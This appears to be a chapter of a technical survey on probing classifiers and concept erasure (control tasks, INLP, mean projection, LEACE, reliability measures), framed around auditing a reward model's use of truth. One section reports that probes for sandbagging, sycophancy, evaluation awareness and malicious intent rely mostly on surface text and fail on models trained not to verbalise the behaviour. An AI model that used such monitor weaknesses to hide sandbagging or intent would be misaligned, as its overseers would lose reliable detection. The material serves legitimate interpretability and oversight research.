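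An auditor who fits a truth probe to a reward model's answers about capitals could build a similar control by giving each city a random label. If the probe learns those labels easily, it may have succeeded on the real task only by memorising that "Sydney" usually goes with false answers. The auditor could then test it on questions to which Sydney is the right answer, which a probe that had only memorised this would get wrong.

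Control tasks can change a study's conclusion. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) used MLP probes to look for answers that simpler readouts had missed. When the task was to name an object's colour, the probes included the right colour in their top ten predictions more than 82 per cent of the time in all six models. Nadaf rejected all six apparent discoveries because the control showed that the probes were relying on label frequencies, since a few common colours cover most objects.

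### Properties that a network encodes without needing them

A probe can pass a good control task and still detect something that plays no part in the network's task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained one set of networks only on pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense never varied and couldn't help with the task. They probed these networks for the tense of new sentences and compared them with networks trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

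The probe detected tense almost equally well whether or not tense had varied in training. For one recurrent architecture, it reached 82.8 per cent accuracy on networks trained only on the past tense and 82.9 per cent on the others; guessing gives 50. The results for whether the subject or object was singular or plural were similar. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues used random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy for tense fell to about 63 per cent in both cases, which is still above chance.

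Tense did not vary in the past-tense data, so the networks had no incentive to encode it or discard it. In a second experiment, Ravichander and colleagues used a property that did vary. The network received two strings of the letters a and b and had to decide whether they began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings, which did not affect the answer. A probe could still identify the strings that contained a c with accuracy well above chance. Its accuracy fell when the researchers made the hidden state smaller, which suggests that networks keep irrelevant information partly because they have room for it.

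These networks were small and predated the transformers in current reward models, but reward models are, if anything, more exposed to the problem. They too start from pretrained representations, and their hidden states have thousands of entries. A successful truth probe on a reward model may reflect only what the model learned in pretraining. Running the same probe on the original language model would show how much preference training added.

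### XORs of arbitrary features

Marks's post reports a stranger case, in which a language model encodes combinations of features that it has no evident reason to combine. Marks took statements such as "The city of Chicago is not in the United States", put "Alice:" before half of them and "Bob:" before the rest, and ran them through LLaMA-2-13B. The two features were whether the statement began with "Alice" and whether it contained "not". Their XOR is true when exactly one of them is true.

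If the hidden states held only these two features, each along its own direction, the four combinations would sit at the corners of a rectangle, with the two where the XOR is true diagonally opposite. No straight line separates one diagonal from the other, so a linear probe could get at most three corners right, or 75 per cent. But in every case that Marks tried, a linear probe for the XOR was perfect or nearly so. In the network with scrambled weights, it did no better than 75 per cent. The extra information therefore comes from training, not just from having many dimensions.

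It isn't clear how general this is or why it happens. A reader who tried a similar test on another model, with the sentiment of Amazon reviews as one feature, got above 90 per cent accuracy on each feature but at most 75 per cent on their XOR. One suggested cause, from the post's discussion, is interference. If some of the same attention heads carry both "Alice" and "not", the representation of "Alice" will shift slightly when "not" is present, and a probe can detect that shift even though the model never computed the XOR for any purpose.

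XOR features give a probe a way to fail on new data. Write two features as a and b, each +1 or −1, so that their product ab stands for the XOR (with the sign reversed), and suppose that the hidden state is

h = (a, b, ab)

An auditor trains a probe for a on representations h = (a, b, ab), using data where b is always −1. There ab = −a, so the first and third entries are equally informative, and the probe learns the weights (1, 0, −1). On new data with b = +1, its output is a − ab = a − a = 0 for every example, so it doesn't separate the classes. If the XOR is half as prominent, with h = (a, b, ab/2), the weights become (1, 0, −1/2). The output on the new data is then a − a/4 = 3a/4, so the probe classifies every example correctly, but with a smaller margin.

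Real probes often work on new data, so XORs are probably less prominent than the features they combine. In Marks's experiments, a truth probe trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, but one trained on statements without "not" worked less well on statements that contained it. Truth probes for reward models therefore need training data with both "Canberra is the capital" and "Sydney is not the capital", even if negation is uncorrelated with truth.

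### Confounds in safety probes

The largest known errors in probes for safety-relevant concepts come from simple correlations between the concept and something else in the data. Sahoo and colleagues probed Qwen3-14B for three kinds of reasoning and took the examples of each kind from a different benchmark. The probe reached 100 per cent accuracy in cross-validation, and none of 5,000 random shufflings of the labels came close. But a probe trained to identify the benchmark also reached 100 per cent, because the two sets of labels are identical. No control with random labels can detect this problem, because randomizing the labels removes their link to the benchmark as well as their link to the kind of reasoning.

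The dataset that Sahoo and colleagues used is not enough to determine whether their probe detected kinds of reasoning or format alone. They conclude that it detected format alone, mainly because accuracy fell to chance after they used regression to remove format, including the identity of the benchmark, from the hidden states. But removing the benchmark's identity also removes the difference between the groups' average hidden states, whatever caused it. Without that difference, a linear probe can't separate the groups, so accuracy would have dropped to chance even if the model did represent the kinds of reasoning.

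A better test changes the suspected cue while keeping the concept the same. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, examined probes for sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), sycophancy and bias. In many test sets the text reveals the behaviour, for instance because the system prompt asks for it or the model mentions it in its chain of thought. Filtering out those tokens lowered the probes' AUC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

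Filtering could also remove the hidden states in which a model represents its intention, so the drop alone is ambiguous. The researchers therefore trained models to show the behaviours without putting them into words. On these models, the bias probe had an AUC of 0.58, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered test, and the sandbagging probe had an AUC of 0.51, compared with 0.89. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, so the sandbagging probe did almost no better than guessing.

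Other studies from 2026 reach similar conclusions. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* finds that probes for whether a model recognises a test mostly respond to the structured format of benchmark questions, and fail on free-form prompts. *The Illusion of Intent* reports probes for malicious requests whose AUC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the most predictive words were removed. A probe with no useful information would score about 0.5. A score below 0.10 means that the probe almost always ranked harmless requests above malicious ones, so the remaining cues must have been associated with the wrong label.

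A text-only baseline can help show whether a probe's accuracy reflects only surface wording. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares its probe with a classifier trained on short runs of characters from the text, without any hidden states. If the classifier does as well as the probe, the labels in that dataset can be predicted from surface wording, and the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the model represents anything deeper. The model may still represent the concept, but showing this requires data in which the wording doesn't predict the concept.

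### Low accuracy on something the network uses

Probes can also err in the other direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studies a 12-layer vision transformer that counted one to ten black shapes without error. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, keeps a hidden state for each patch, and gathers information for its answer in one extra token, called CLS.

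Researchers took an image with two objects and a second image with one of them removed. They then copied the remaining object's hidden state from the first image into the second. This replaced one hidden state of the object with another, so the number of objects didn't change. But in the middle layers, the copy changed the network's answer from 1 to 2. The object's hidden state must have carried some information about the rest of the first image, and the network used it. Linear probes on such states in the same layers recovered the total count poorly.

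In the final layers, by contrast, probes on the object patches recovered the count with more than 90 per cent accuracy, but copying those states no longer affected the answer. Probe accuracy on the CLS token also passed 90 per cent in the middle layers, yet copying the token changed the answer only in the last layers. Huang and Chang saw the same patterns in 20 pairs of images. They tentatively suggest that attention in the middle layers is still moving information from the patches into CLS, so a copied CLS state soon receives new information from the image it was copied into.

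The low probe accuracy in the middle layers has at least two possible explanations. With 100 images per count and a quarter of them held out, each probe had about 750 training examples of 768 entries each, so few that a linear probe could fit any labels, and more data might have improved the test accuracy. The states may also carry only rough information about the count. When Huang and Chang copied one object from an image with three objects into an image with only that object, the answer rose to 2 but never to 3. A probe trained to predict the exact count can miss a signal that indicates only that there are more objects.

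In a reward model, the last token has the same role as CLS because the head reads only that token. An auditor who probes the last token in a middle layer could find a concept that has no effect there yet, and could miss one that is still encoded at other tokens and reaches the last token in a later layer.

### What a control task cannot show

Even perfect controls would not show whether the reward head uses a concept, because control tasks change the labels researchers give a probe and leave the network's computation unchanged. In the earlier toy example, with h = (q + c, c), the reward heads (2, −2) and (2, 0) read the same hidden states, but the first ignores truth and the second rewards it. Any probe for truth has the same accuracy and selectivity under both heads, since neither depends on w_r.

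Even when a probe passes every control, its weights don't give a reliable direction to compare with w_r. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's probes, the median cosine between the weights and the pattern (the direction along which the hidden states differ between the two classes) was only 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen. To get evidence that a concept is used, an auditor has to intervene on the hidden states themselves, for instance by amnesic probing.

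## Amnesic probing: removing a concept and measuring the change in output

Amnesic probing assumes that if a model uses a concept, erasing that concept from its hidden states should make the model perform worse. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method with a study of BERT, a 12-layer language model trained to fill in missing words. The study tested whether BERT uses grammatical properties, such as a word's part of speech, when it predicts words.

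The main experiment in "Amnesic Probing" resembles an audit of a reward head because it edits the hidden states after the last layer, so the edit can affect only the final word-prediction step. BERT was given the whole sentence, including the word it had to predict, and before any edit it got about 94 per cent of words right.

### Removal by iterative nullspace projection

To delete a property, Elazar and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) had introduced in *Null It Out*. It works in rounds:

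1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the hidden states.
2. Project the hidden states onto the probe's null space. For a yes-or-no property and a probe with weights w_c, this replaces h with h − [(w_c · h) / (w_c · w_c)] w_c. The probe now gives the same output for every word.
3. Train a new probe on the projected states and project again.
4. Stop when a new probe can't beat the majority class, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. Elazar and colleagues allowed a margin of one percentage point.

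A property with k possible labels needs a probe with k weight vectors, so each round removes k directions. Coarse part of speech has 12 labels, and removing it took 22 rounds. This eliminated 264 directions, about a third of the 768 dimensions in BERT's hidden states.

One round of projection is rarely enough because several directions can encode the same property. In the toy example, h = (q + c, c), where q is quality and c is truth. The first probe is (0, 1), and projecting it out leaves (q + c, 0). If q follows a normal distribution, a new probe that uses the first entry still classifies about 84 per cent of responses correctly. A second round removes that entry too, leaving (0, 0), which erases quality along with truth.

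After the last round, Elazar and colleagues passed the edited states to the word-prediction step and measured accuracy and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / p′(v)]

where p(v) and p′(v) are the probabilities that BERT gave to word v before and after the edit, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Accuracy changes only when a different word comes out on top, whereas the KL divergence registers any shift in the probabilities. For a reward model, the natural counterparts are the share of preference pairs that it ranks correctly and the change in the scores themselves.

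### The two controls

Deleting hundreds of directions would hurt most models, whatever information those directions carried. For each property, Elazar and colleagues therefore also deleted the same number of random directions. If the random deletion did as much damage, they concluded that they had no evidence that the model used the property.

The second control tests whether the deletion also removed information that merely correlates with the property, such as a word's position in the sentence. Elazar and colleagues gave the true label back by attaching 32 extra numbers to each edited hidden state, with a different set for each label. They trained these numbers together with a new output layer and kept the rest of BERT frozen. If accuracy recovers, losing the label is enough to explain the drop. This is a lenient test of intervention selectivity, because the retrained output layer may also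 learn to make up for other losses. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that INLP could have removed unrelated properties even when accuracy recovers.

"Amnesic Probing" argues that Hewitt and Liang's control task doesn't suit its method, because erasing what the control probe found erases word identity, which BERT needs to predict words. The paper reports the test anyway. Erasing the control task's random labels hurt BERT's predictions more than deleting random directions did, but less than erasing the real properties did.

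### Results for BERT

The results in the table are percentages, except for the number of directions. Dependency labels describe a word's grammatical role, such as subject or object. Before the edits, BERT predicted 94.12 per cent of words correctly on the data for the first three properties and 94.00 per cent on the data for the other three.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Majority class | Words correct after removal | After random removal | With label given back |
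|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.00 | 11.44 | 7.05 | 12.31 | 73.78 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.50 | 13.22 | 12.31 | 56.47 | 92.68 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.34 | 31.76 | 61.92 | 89.65 | 97.26 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.53 | 86.09 | 83.14 | 92.56 | 96.06 |
| Phrase start | 36 | 85.12 | 59.25 | 94.21 | 93.75 | 96.96 |
| Phrase end | 22 | 83.09 | 58.51 | 94.32 | 93.86 | 96.93 |

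Coarse part of speech gives the clearest positive result. Removing it cut accuracy to 61.92 per cent, while removing 264 random directions lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. The KL divergence was 3.21 after removing part of speech and 0.36 after the random removal. When the label was added back, accuracy rose above its original level, because the label is extra information and the new output layer had extra training.

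The result for dependency labels is much weaker. Deleting 738 random directions alone cut accuracy to 12.31 per cent, so the choice of directions explains only about 5 of the 87 points lost. Giving the label back raised accuracy to only 73.78 per cent, and Elazar and colleagues concluded that INLP had removed unrelated features too.

The probe can detect phrase starts, but they appear to have no effect on BERT's predictions. The probe beat the majority class by 26 points, yet removing the property left BERT's accuracy at 94.21 per cent, slightly higher than before. Gains on some words could have offset losses on others, but the KL divergence was only 0.01, the same as for the random deletion, so BERT's probabilities hardly changed. Damage to other information doesn't explain the result either, because it would normally lower accuracy.

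This finding covers only the last step of the network. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers. In a second set of experiments, they hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in its original training. Removing phrase starts and phrase ends lowered performance by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. When they removed the properties from one layer at a time, layers 5 to 7 mattered most. Barez and colleagues caution more generally that unchanged performance doesn't prove that a model ignores the information, because a redundant copy or another pathway may preserve the behaviour.

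BERT's errors are further evidence that it had lost part-of-speech information. When the word was hidden, removing coarse part of speech reduced accuracy from 78 to 4 per cent on conjunctions and from 82 to 17 per cent on determiners, such as "the", but only from 43 to 34 per cent on nouns. In some sentences BERT predicted "rotate" in place of "and", or "final" in place of "a". Across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or a verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times after. An auditor who erases truth from a reward model could similarly check that the scores change mainly where one response is true and the other false.

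### Probe accuracy and importance

Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and importance across the six properties (p = 0.871), but six points can show very little. A rank correlation over so few points has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, and an estimate near zero is compatible with true values from roughly −0.8 to 0.8. The properties also aren't independent, since two are versions of part of speech and two mark the edges of phrases.

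The result also depends on how probe performance is measured. The named-entity probe has the highest accuracy of the six, at 93.53 per cent, but always guessing the majority class would score 86.09. Ranking the properties by how far the probe beats the majority class changes the rank correlation with the accuracy drop from −0.09 to 0.77. The more directions INLP deleted for a property, from 22 for phrase ends to 738 for dependency labels, the larger the drop, so the drop partly measures how much was deleted. The phrase boundaries are better evidence than the correlation, because one clear case is enough to show that a property can be easy to read and still have no effect on the next step.

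### Mean projection and LEACE

INLP removes so many directions because it deletes the probe's weights (the filter), when it needs to remove the difference between the class means (the pattern). *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same mean hidden state. This is because a linear probe's average output over a class equals its output at the class mean. When the means are equal, the average output is the same for every class, and any variation around it can only add to the loss. The proof covers convex losses, including the log loss that researchers normally use to train probes.

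For a yes-or-no concept, one projection can make the means equal. Mean projection uses the unit vector u that points along Δμ, the difference between the two class means:

h′ = h − (u · h) u

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) found that mean projection removed gender from a set of word vectors with one projection, while INLP needed 10 to 15. The paper recommended mean projection for amnesic probing because it disturbs the rest of the vector space less. Both methods prevent only linear probes from recovering gender. A small nonlinear network still recovered it with 82 per cent accuracy after mean projection and 85 per cent after INLP.

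LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, also makes the means equal, but it changes the hidden states as little as possible. For two classes it computes

h′ = h − Δμ · [w · (h − μ)] / (w · Δμ), with w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

where μ is the mean of all hidden states and Σ is their covariance matrix. Here w is the filter. LEACE uses the filter to measure how much of the concept a hidden state contains, then subtracts that amount along the pattern. With more than two classes, it first rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in every direction. It then projects out the directions that correlate with the labels and undoes the rescaling. Of all edits that consist of a matrix multiplication and a shift, and that make the class means equal, this one has the smallest mean squared distance from the original states.

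In the toy example, Δμ is (2, 2). Mean projection removes the component of h along (1, 1) and leaves (q/2, −q/2). For LEACE, w is (0, 2), so w · h is 2c and w · Δμ is 4. LEACE therefore subtracts (2, 2) · 2c/4 = (c, c), which leaves (q, 0). The table compares the scores the two reward heads then give.

| Removal method | Hidden state | Score from head (2, −2) | Score from head (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
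| None | (q + c, c) | 2q | 2q + 2c |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Mean projection | (q/2, −q/2) | 2q | q |
| LEACE | (q, 0) | 2q | 2q |

The head (2, −2) ignores truth, so removing truth shouldn't change its score. Mean projection and LEACE both pass this test, but INLP reduces every score to zero, which makes the head look dependent on truth. For the head (2, 0), only LEACE gives the correct result, 2q, which removes the contribution of truth and keeps the weight on quality unchanged. Mean projection halves that weight because the direction of quality, (1, 0), overlaps with (1, 1). Here the halving doesn't change which of two responses scores higher. In a real model with several qualities, the projection could shrink some more than others and change the ranking, and an auditor might then attribute the whole change to truth.

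Both edited states still contain q in full, so a retrained head could recover the score 2q from either. The difference between the methods matters in amnesic probing because the rest of the model stays fixed, with weights suited to the original hidden states.

Mean projection and LEACE both move the hidden state only along Δμ. For a linear reward head, erasing a concept from the final hidden state can therefore change the reward only if w_r · Δμ is nonzero, so an auditor can compute that dot product instead of running the experiment. Erasure is more informative at earlier layers.

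Belrose and colleagues also applied LEACE at every layer of larger language models, fitting each layer's edit after making the edits to earlier layers. They removed part of speech and measured how many bits the model needed per byte of text, where more bits mean worse predictions. For LLaMA 7B, bits per byte rose from 0.69 to 1.73, while random deletions left the figure at 0.69. An orthogonal method that is equivalent to mean projection for two classes raised it to 3.24. They conclude that using the orthogonal method alone would have led them to overestimate the effect of part of speech. Mean projection leads to the same error in the toy example.

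LEACE may also have caused some of this extra damage. For Pythia 6.9B, it raised the figure from 0.64 to 3.57, which is worse than the 2.66 of a predictor that uses only token frequencies. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should do at least as well as that predictor.

### The BERT experiments repeated

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the BERT experiments with all three removal methods. It covered only dependency labels and the two versions of part of speech, because the data for the other properties were no longer available. The table shows the percentage of words that BERT predicted correctly after each removal, with the result for removing an equal number of random directions in brackets. Accuracy before removal was again 94.12%.

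| Removal method | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.74 (4.67) | 14.60 (4.86) | 72.95 (90.21) |
| Mean projection | 79.49 (93.98) | 65.39 (93.85) | 86.87 (94.05) |
| LEACE | 86.82 (93.71) | 70.96 (94.01) | 90.18 (93.95) |

With INLP, random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion for two of the three properties. Under the original study's rule, those two results are not evidence that BERT uses the property. The result for fine part of speech reverses the earlier finding, apparently because INLP ran for more rounds. It removed 765 directions, up from 585 in the earlier study, and accuracy after random deletion was 4.86 per cent, down from 56.47. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the extra rounds largely to random factors, such as the probes' starting weights. If so, the test is unreliable, because its result depends on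 when INLP happens to stop.

Mean projection and LEACE removed only 41, 45 and 12 directions. Random deletions of that size reduced performance by less than half a point. The targeted deletions clearly reduced it in every case, but much less than INLP did. For coarse part of speech, the drop was 3.9 points with LEACE, compared with 32.2 for INLP in the original study and 21.2 in the re-run. Incomplete removal doesn't explain the gap, because a probe trained after LEACE predicted coarse part of speech with 26 per cent accuracy, compared with 34 per cent after INLP. Most of INLP's effect must therefore have come from removing something other than linearly readable part of speech.

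The newer methods also do better in the gold-label control. When the dependency labels were given back, accuracy reached 87.06 per cent after INLP and 96.58 per cent after LEACE. These final figures can be compared across methods, but the reported gains of 81 to 97 points overstate the labels' contribution. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues had to remove part of BERT's output module to attach the labels, and this left the edited models below 6 per cent accuracy before retraining. Some of the recovery must therefore come from training the new output layer, and retraining it without the labels would show how much.

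### Which of the original conclusions survive

The re-run still supports the finding that BERT uses part of speech in its last step, and it supports the finding about dependency labels more strongly than the original experiment did. Both findings also hold when the word is hidden. In that case, removing fine part of speech with LEACE lowered accuracy by 19 points, compared with 9 for dependency labels and 7 for coarse part of speech, while the random deletions lowered it by less than half a point. The pattern of errors also holds in the re-run, where mean projection lowered accuracy by 68 points on determiners and 5 on nouns.

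The sizes of the effects and their order both change when LEACE replaces INLP. Dependency labels seemed most important in the original study, which used INLP, but LEACE did the most damage when it removed fine-grained part of speech. Elazar and colleagues had warned against ranking the properties, because INLP deleted a different share of the hidden state for each one.

The finding about depth in "Amnesic Probing" has partial support. With the word visible, removing coarse part of speech caused the largest loss, 41 points, at layer 11, even though a probe could read it with over 80 per cent accuracy at every layer. Belrose and colleagues also got their largest drop at layer 11 when they used LEACE, which deleted 17 dimensions, but at layer 6 when they used INLP, which deleted 360.

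The 2025 re-run did not retest phrase boundaries or named entities. INLP's main fault is that it removes too much, which tends to make an unused property look used. This is less of a concern for the phrase-boundary result than for the others, because accuracy held up even after INLP had removed 36 directions for a property with two labels. The named-entity result is a drop, so it could shrink with LEACE as the others did.

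### Harder controls

INLP sometimes passes its random control. In *Refit the Probe*, erasing the tracked quantity with INLP reduced the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71 and 89 per cent in relative terms, while erasing random subspaces of the same dimension reduced it by less than 3 per cent. Deleting only the first probe's direction had suggested that the models hardly relied on the information.

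With LEACE, the random control has the opposite problem and is too easy to pass. In a reward model with 4,096 entries per hidden state, a random direction carries on average 1/4,096 of the variance, so deleting it will rarely change the output. Deleting almost any direction along which hidden states vary a lot would change the output more, whether or not that direction is related to the concept.

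*What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026) uses a stricter comparison. It uses LEACE to erase physical concepts from a network that sorts jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions, into ten classes. It then compares each loss of accuracy with the losses from erasing 999 random subspaces of the same rank, drawn to reflect how the hidden states differ between jets. By chance, the targeted erasure would do more damage than all 999 only once in 1,000 times. The study also checks that the erasure was complete and, as a positive control, that erasing the jet's true class makes the network's accuracy collapse, as it must if the method works.

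For a reward model, the corresponding positive control would be to erase the label "preferred by annotators". This should push accuracy on preference pairs towards 50 per cent. If accuracy stays high, the erasure isn't working in that model, so the auditor can't interpret an unchanged score after erasing truth.

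## Why a removal experiment can give the wrong answer

Suppose an auditor deletes the concept of truth from a reward model's hidden states and the scores stay the same. For this to be evidence that the model doesn't use the concept, the deletion must have worked and later layers must not have made up for the loss. If the scores change, that is evidence that the model uses the concept only when the deletion has left everything else intact. Removal experiments often violate one of these conditions without any visible sign.

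### Deleting only the probe's direction

The simplest removal experiment stops after the first round of INLP, which turns the toy state h = (q + c, c) into (q + c, 0). The reward head (2, 0), which rewards truth, gives 2q + 2c both before and after, so truth seems not to matter. The head (2, −2), which ignores truth, gives 2q before and 2q + 2c after, because the second entry is now 0 and no longer cancels the c in the first, so truth seems to matter. The experiment gives the wrong answer for both heads because a new probe can still read truth from the first entry.

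*Refit the Probe* tested how common this is in 60 small trained networks, with four training runs for each combination of three tasks and five architectures. Each network had to track parity, the order of three objects under repeated shuffling, or the nesting depth in a string of brackets (the Dyck task). In 58 of the networks, a probe fitted after the deletion came within 0.02 of the original accuracy.

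On the bracket task, the deletion removed close to a third of the network's accuracy, yet a refitted probe read the nesting depth as well as before. The amount of variance deleted doesn't explain the drop. In a control, random directions were deleted along which the hidden states varied about as much as along the probe's direction, and accuracy fell by at most 0.4 per cent in all 32 settings. So the network depended on something along the probe's direction, but the experiment can't show whether it needed the nesting depth, because a probe could still read the depth after the deletion. The size of such drops is also uncertain. The paper's main text reports drops on parity below 5 per cent, while its appendix gives 19 and 32 per cent for two of the same architectures.

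The paper explains these patterns with a concept y that a network stores twice, as h = (y, y). If the probe uses the first entry, deleting that entry ruins a model that reads it but has no effect on a model that reads the second. In both cases, a refitted probe can still recover y from the second entry. The paper's rule is therefore to refit the probe on the edited states before interpreting any change, or lack of change, in the output. LEACE guarantees that a refitted linear probe will fail, at least on the data used to fit LEACE.

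Deleting a direction can also have no effect because the states hardly vary along it. Researchers often divide each entry of h by its standard deviation before fitting a probe. To use the probe's weights on the original states, they must divide the weights by the same numbers. If two entries have standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, equal weights of 1 become 1 and 100, and the direction points almost entirely along the entry that barely changes. In a pretrained Mamba model (a network that carries a running state instead of using attention), the states varied no more along the probe's parity direction than along a random one, and deleting it reduced performance by 0.02 per cent. *Refit the Probe* disregards single-direction results when the variance along the direction is less than three times the variance along a random one.

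The result also depends on the layer. In the same kind of model, a probe for bracket depth was most accurate at the last of 24 layers, at 99.0 per cent, but deleting its direction there reduced performance by only 0.7 per cent. Deletion four layers earlier reduced it by 46 per cent. An auditor who intervenes only where the probe is most accurate could miss the layers where the model is most sensitive.

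### Traces that survive a larger deletion

Running INLP for many rounds doesn't guarantee removal either. When *Refit the Probe* applied it to pretrained models, probe accuracy fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs before the limit of 256 directions. On parity, where guessing gives 50 per cent, fresh probes still averaged 54 per cent in one model and 64 per cent in the other. The large losses in those experiments came from partial erasure, so the paper treats them as lower bounds on the loss from complete erasure.

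One of the small Mamba networks gave the opposite result. Erasing 23 directions reduced a newly trained parity probe's accuracy to 51.4 per cent but didn't hurt the network's performance. This doesn't establish that the network had a readable concept it didn't use, because the erasure took place at the last layer, where only a normalisation step and the output layer remain. If the output layer is linear, as is usual, it was still reading parity linearly when it gave correct answers. Either the normalisation exposed a trace of parity that the probe couldn't read, or the measurement is wrong.

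Linear erasure can leave nonlinear traces of a concept, and removing them remains an open problem. *Refit the Probe* cites a 2022 experiment in which Ravfogel and colleagues blocked one kind of nonlinear probe and found that this didn't protect against another kind. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes a method designed for this problem. The concept became steadily harder to recover as the method kept fewer dimensions, but keeping fewer dimensions also leaves less room for other information. Nonlinear traces don't matter for a linear reward head if the auditor erases the concept after the final normalisation, but they do matter at earlier layers, because the MLPs that follow can read them.

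### Collateral damage

Refitting the probe shows whether the concept is gone, but not what else was removed. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can use unrelated features even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Their theorem assumes that the concept and the other features occupy separate entries of h, and that the probe is a max-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. On data that a linear probe can separate perfectly, ordinary logistic regression approaches the same solution if training continues long enough.

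Four responses are enough to show the effect. Each has two entries. The first is its quality, and the second is positive if the response is true and negative if it is false. The true responses are (1, 1) and (−1, 3), and the false ones are (−1, −1) and (1, −3), so average quality is the same in both groups. The probe (0, 1) ignores quality and classifies all four correctly, but two of them are only 1 away from its boundary. The probe (1, 1) also classifies all four correctly, and each is about 1.41 away from its boundary. A max-margin probe therefore gives quality as much weight as truth, because quality agrees with truth in the two responses closest to the first probe's boundary.

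Projecting out (1, 1) turns the true response (1, 1) into (0, 0) and the false response (1, −3) into (2, −2). A reward head that depends only on quality scored both responses 1 before the projection, but now scores them 0 and 2. The projection has therefore made a head that ignored truth score the false response higher. Mean projection would avoid the error here, because the difference between the class means is (0, 4), which has no quality component.

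Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on classifiers that should not have relied on the concept being removed. In one experiment, they fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to detect whether one sentence contradicts another. The concept to remove was the presence of words such as "nobody" and "never". To keep the classifier from learning to rely on these words, they trained it only on examples that all had the same value of the concept. This doesn't guarantee that the classifier ignores the concept, since training may leave the relevant weights at their initial values. They then fitted INLP's probes on data in which the concept and the correct answer were correlated to varying degrees. With any correlation, INLP eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. On two sets of tweets, with the author's gender or race as the concept, accuracy fell below 60 per cent.

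Stopping INLP earlier caused a different problem, because the classifier came to depend more on the concept that INLP was supposed to remove. The classifier had to detect number words in artificial sentences, and the concept was sentence length. Length and the right answer agreed in 80 per cent of examples. By the time the classifier's accuracy began to drop, changing the length shifted its predicted probability by about 25 per cent. The shift had been smaller before any removal.

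Kumar and colleagues conclude that amnesic probing will wrongly indicate that a model uses a concept. They describe the method as relying only on the drop in accuracy, but Elazar and colleagues also required the drop to be larger than the one caused by removing random directions. That control does little to prevent the error, because removing a direction that mixes the concept with features the task needs will lower accuracy more than removing a random one, even if the model ignores the concept.

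Their proposed sanity check works better. It requires that a removal method not make a classifier use a concept the classifier previously ignored. For a linear reward head, an auditor can build a head that ignores the concept by subtracting from w_r its component along Δμ, the shift in the mean hidden state between matched true and false responses. In the toy example, this turns (2, 0) into (1, −1), which gives every response a score of q. Deleting the probe's direction changes that score to q + c, so this method fails the check, while LEACE passes because it leaves the score at q.

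### Measuring completeness and selectivity

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) defined two measures to address these concerns. Completeness is how thoroughly an edit changes the target concept, and intervention selectivity is how well it leaves other concepts unchanged. They estimated both with validation probes, which they trained on separate data from the probes that guide the edit.

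The measurements compare probabilities using the total variation distance, TV, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. For a concept with k possible values:

completeness of a removal = 1 − [k / (k − 1)] · TV(after, uniform)

completeness of a switch to another value = 1 − TV(after, target)

intervention selectivity = 1 − TV(after, before) / m

Here "before" and "after" are a validation probe's probabilities before and after the edit. The distribution "uniform" gives every value the same probability, "target" gives the new value a probability of 1, and m is the largest possible distance from "before". The first two lines use the validation probe for the target concept, and the third uses one for another concept. The overall score, which Canby and colleagues call reliability, is the harmonic mean 2CS / (C + S) of completeness C and selectivity S. It is low whenever either is low,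 so an edit that does nothing scores zero despite its perfect selectivity.

Suppose an auditor tries to remove truth, but the truth probe still gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. These are a distance of 0.3 from 0.5 and 0.5, so completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. The removal also changes a politeness probe's probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, which is again a distance of 0.3. With m = 0.9, selectivity is 1 − 0.3 / 0.9, or about 0.67. The harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity is 0.5.

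Canby and colleagues applied the measurements to BERT's choice of verb form in Wikipedia sentences. In "the boy with the keys … the door", the missing verb should be "locks" because "boy" is singular, even though "keys" is plural. The edits targeted the grammatical number of the subject and were meant to leave alone the number of the noun just before the verb. The two are correlated in ordinary text. The researchers removed this correlation from the validation probes' training data but kept it for the probes that guided the edits, as an auditor with real data might have to.

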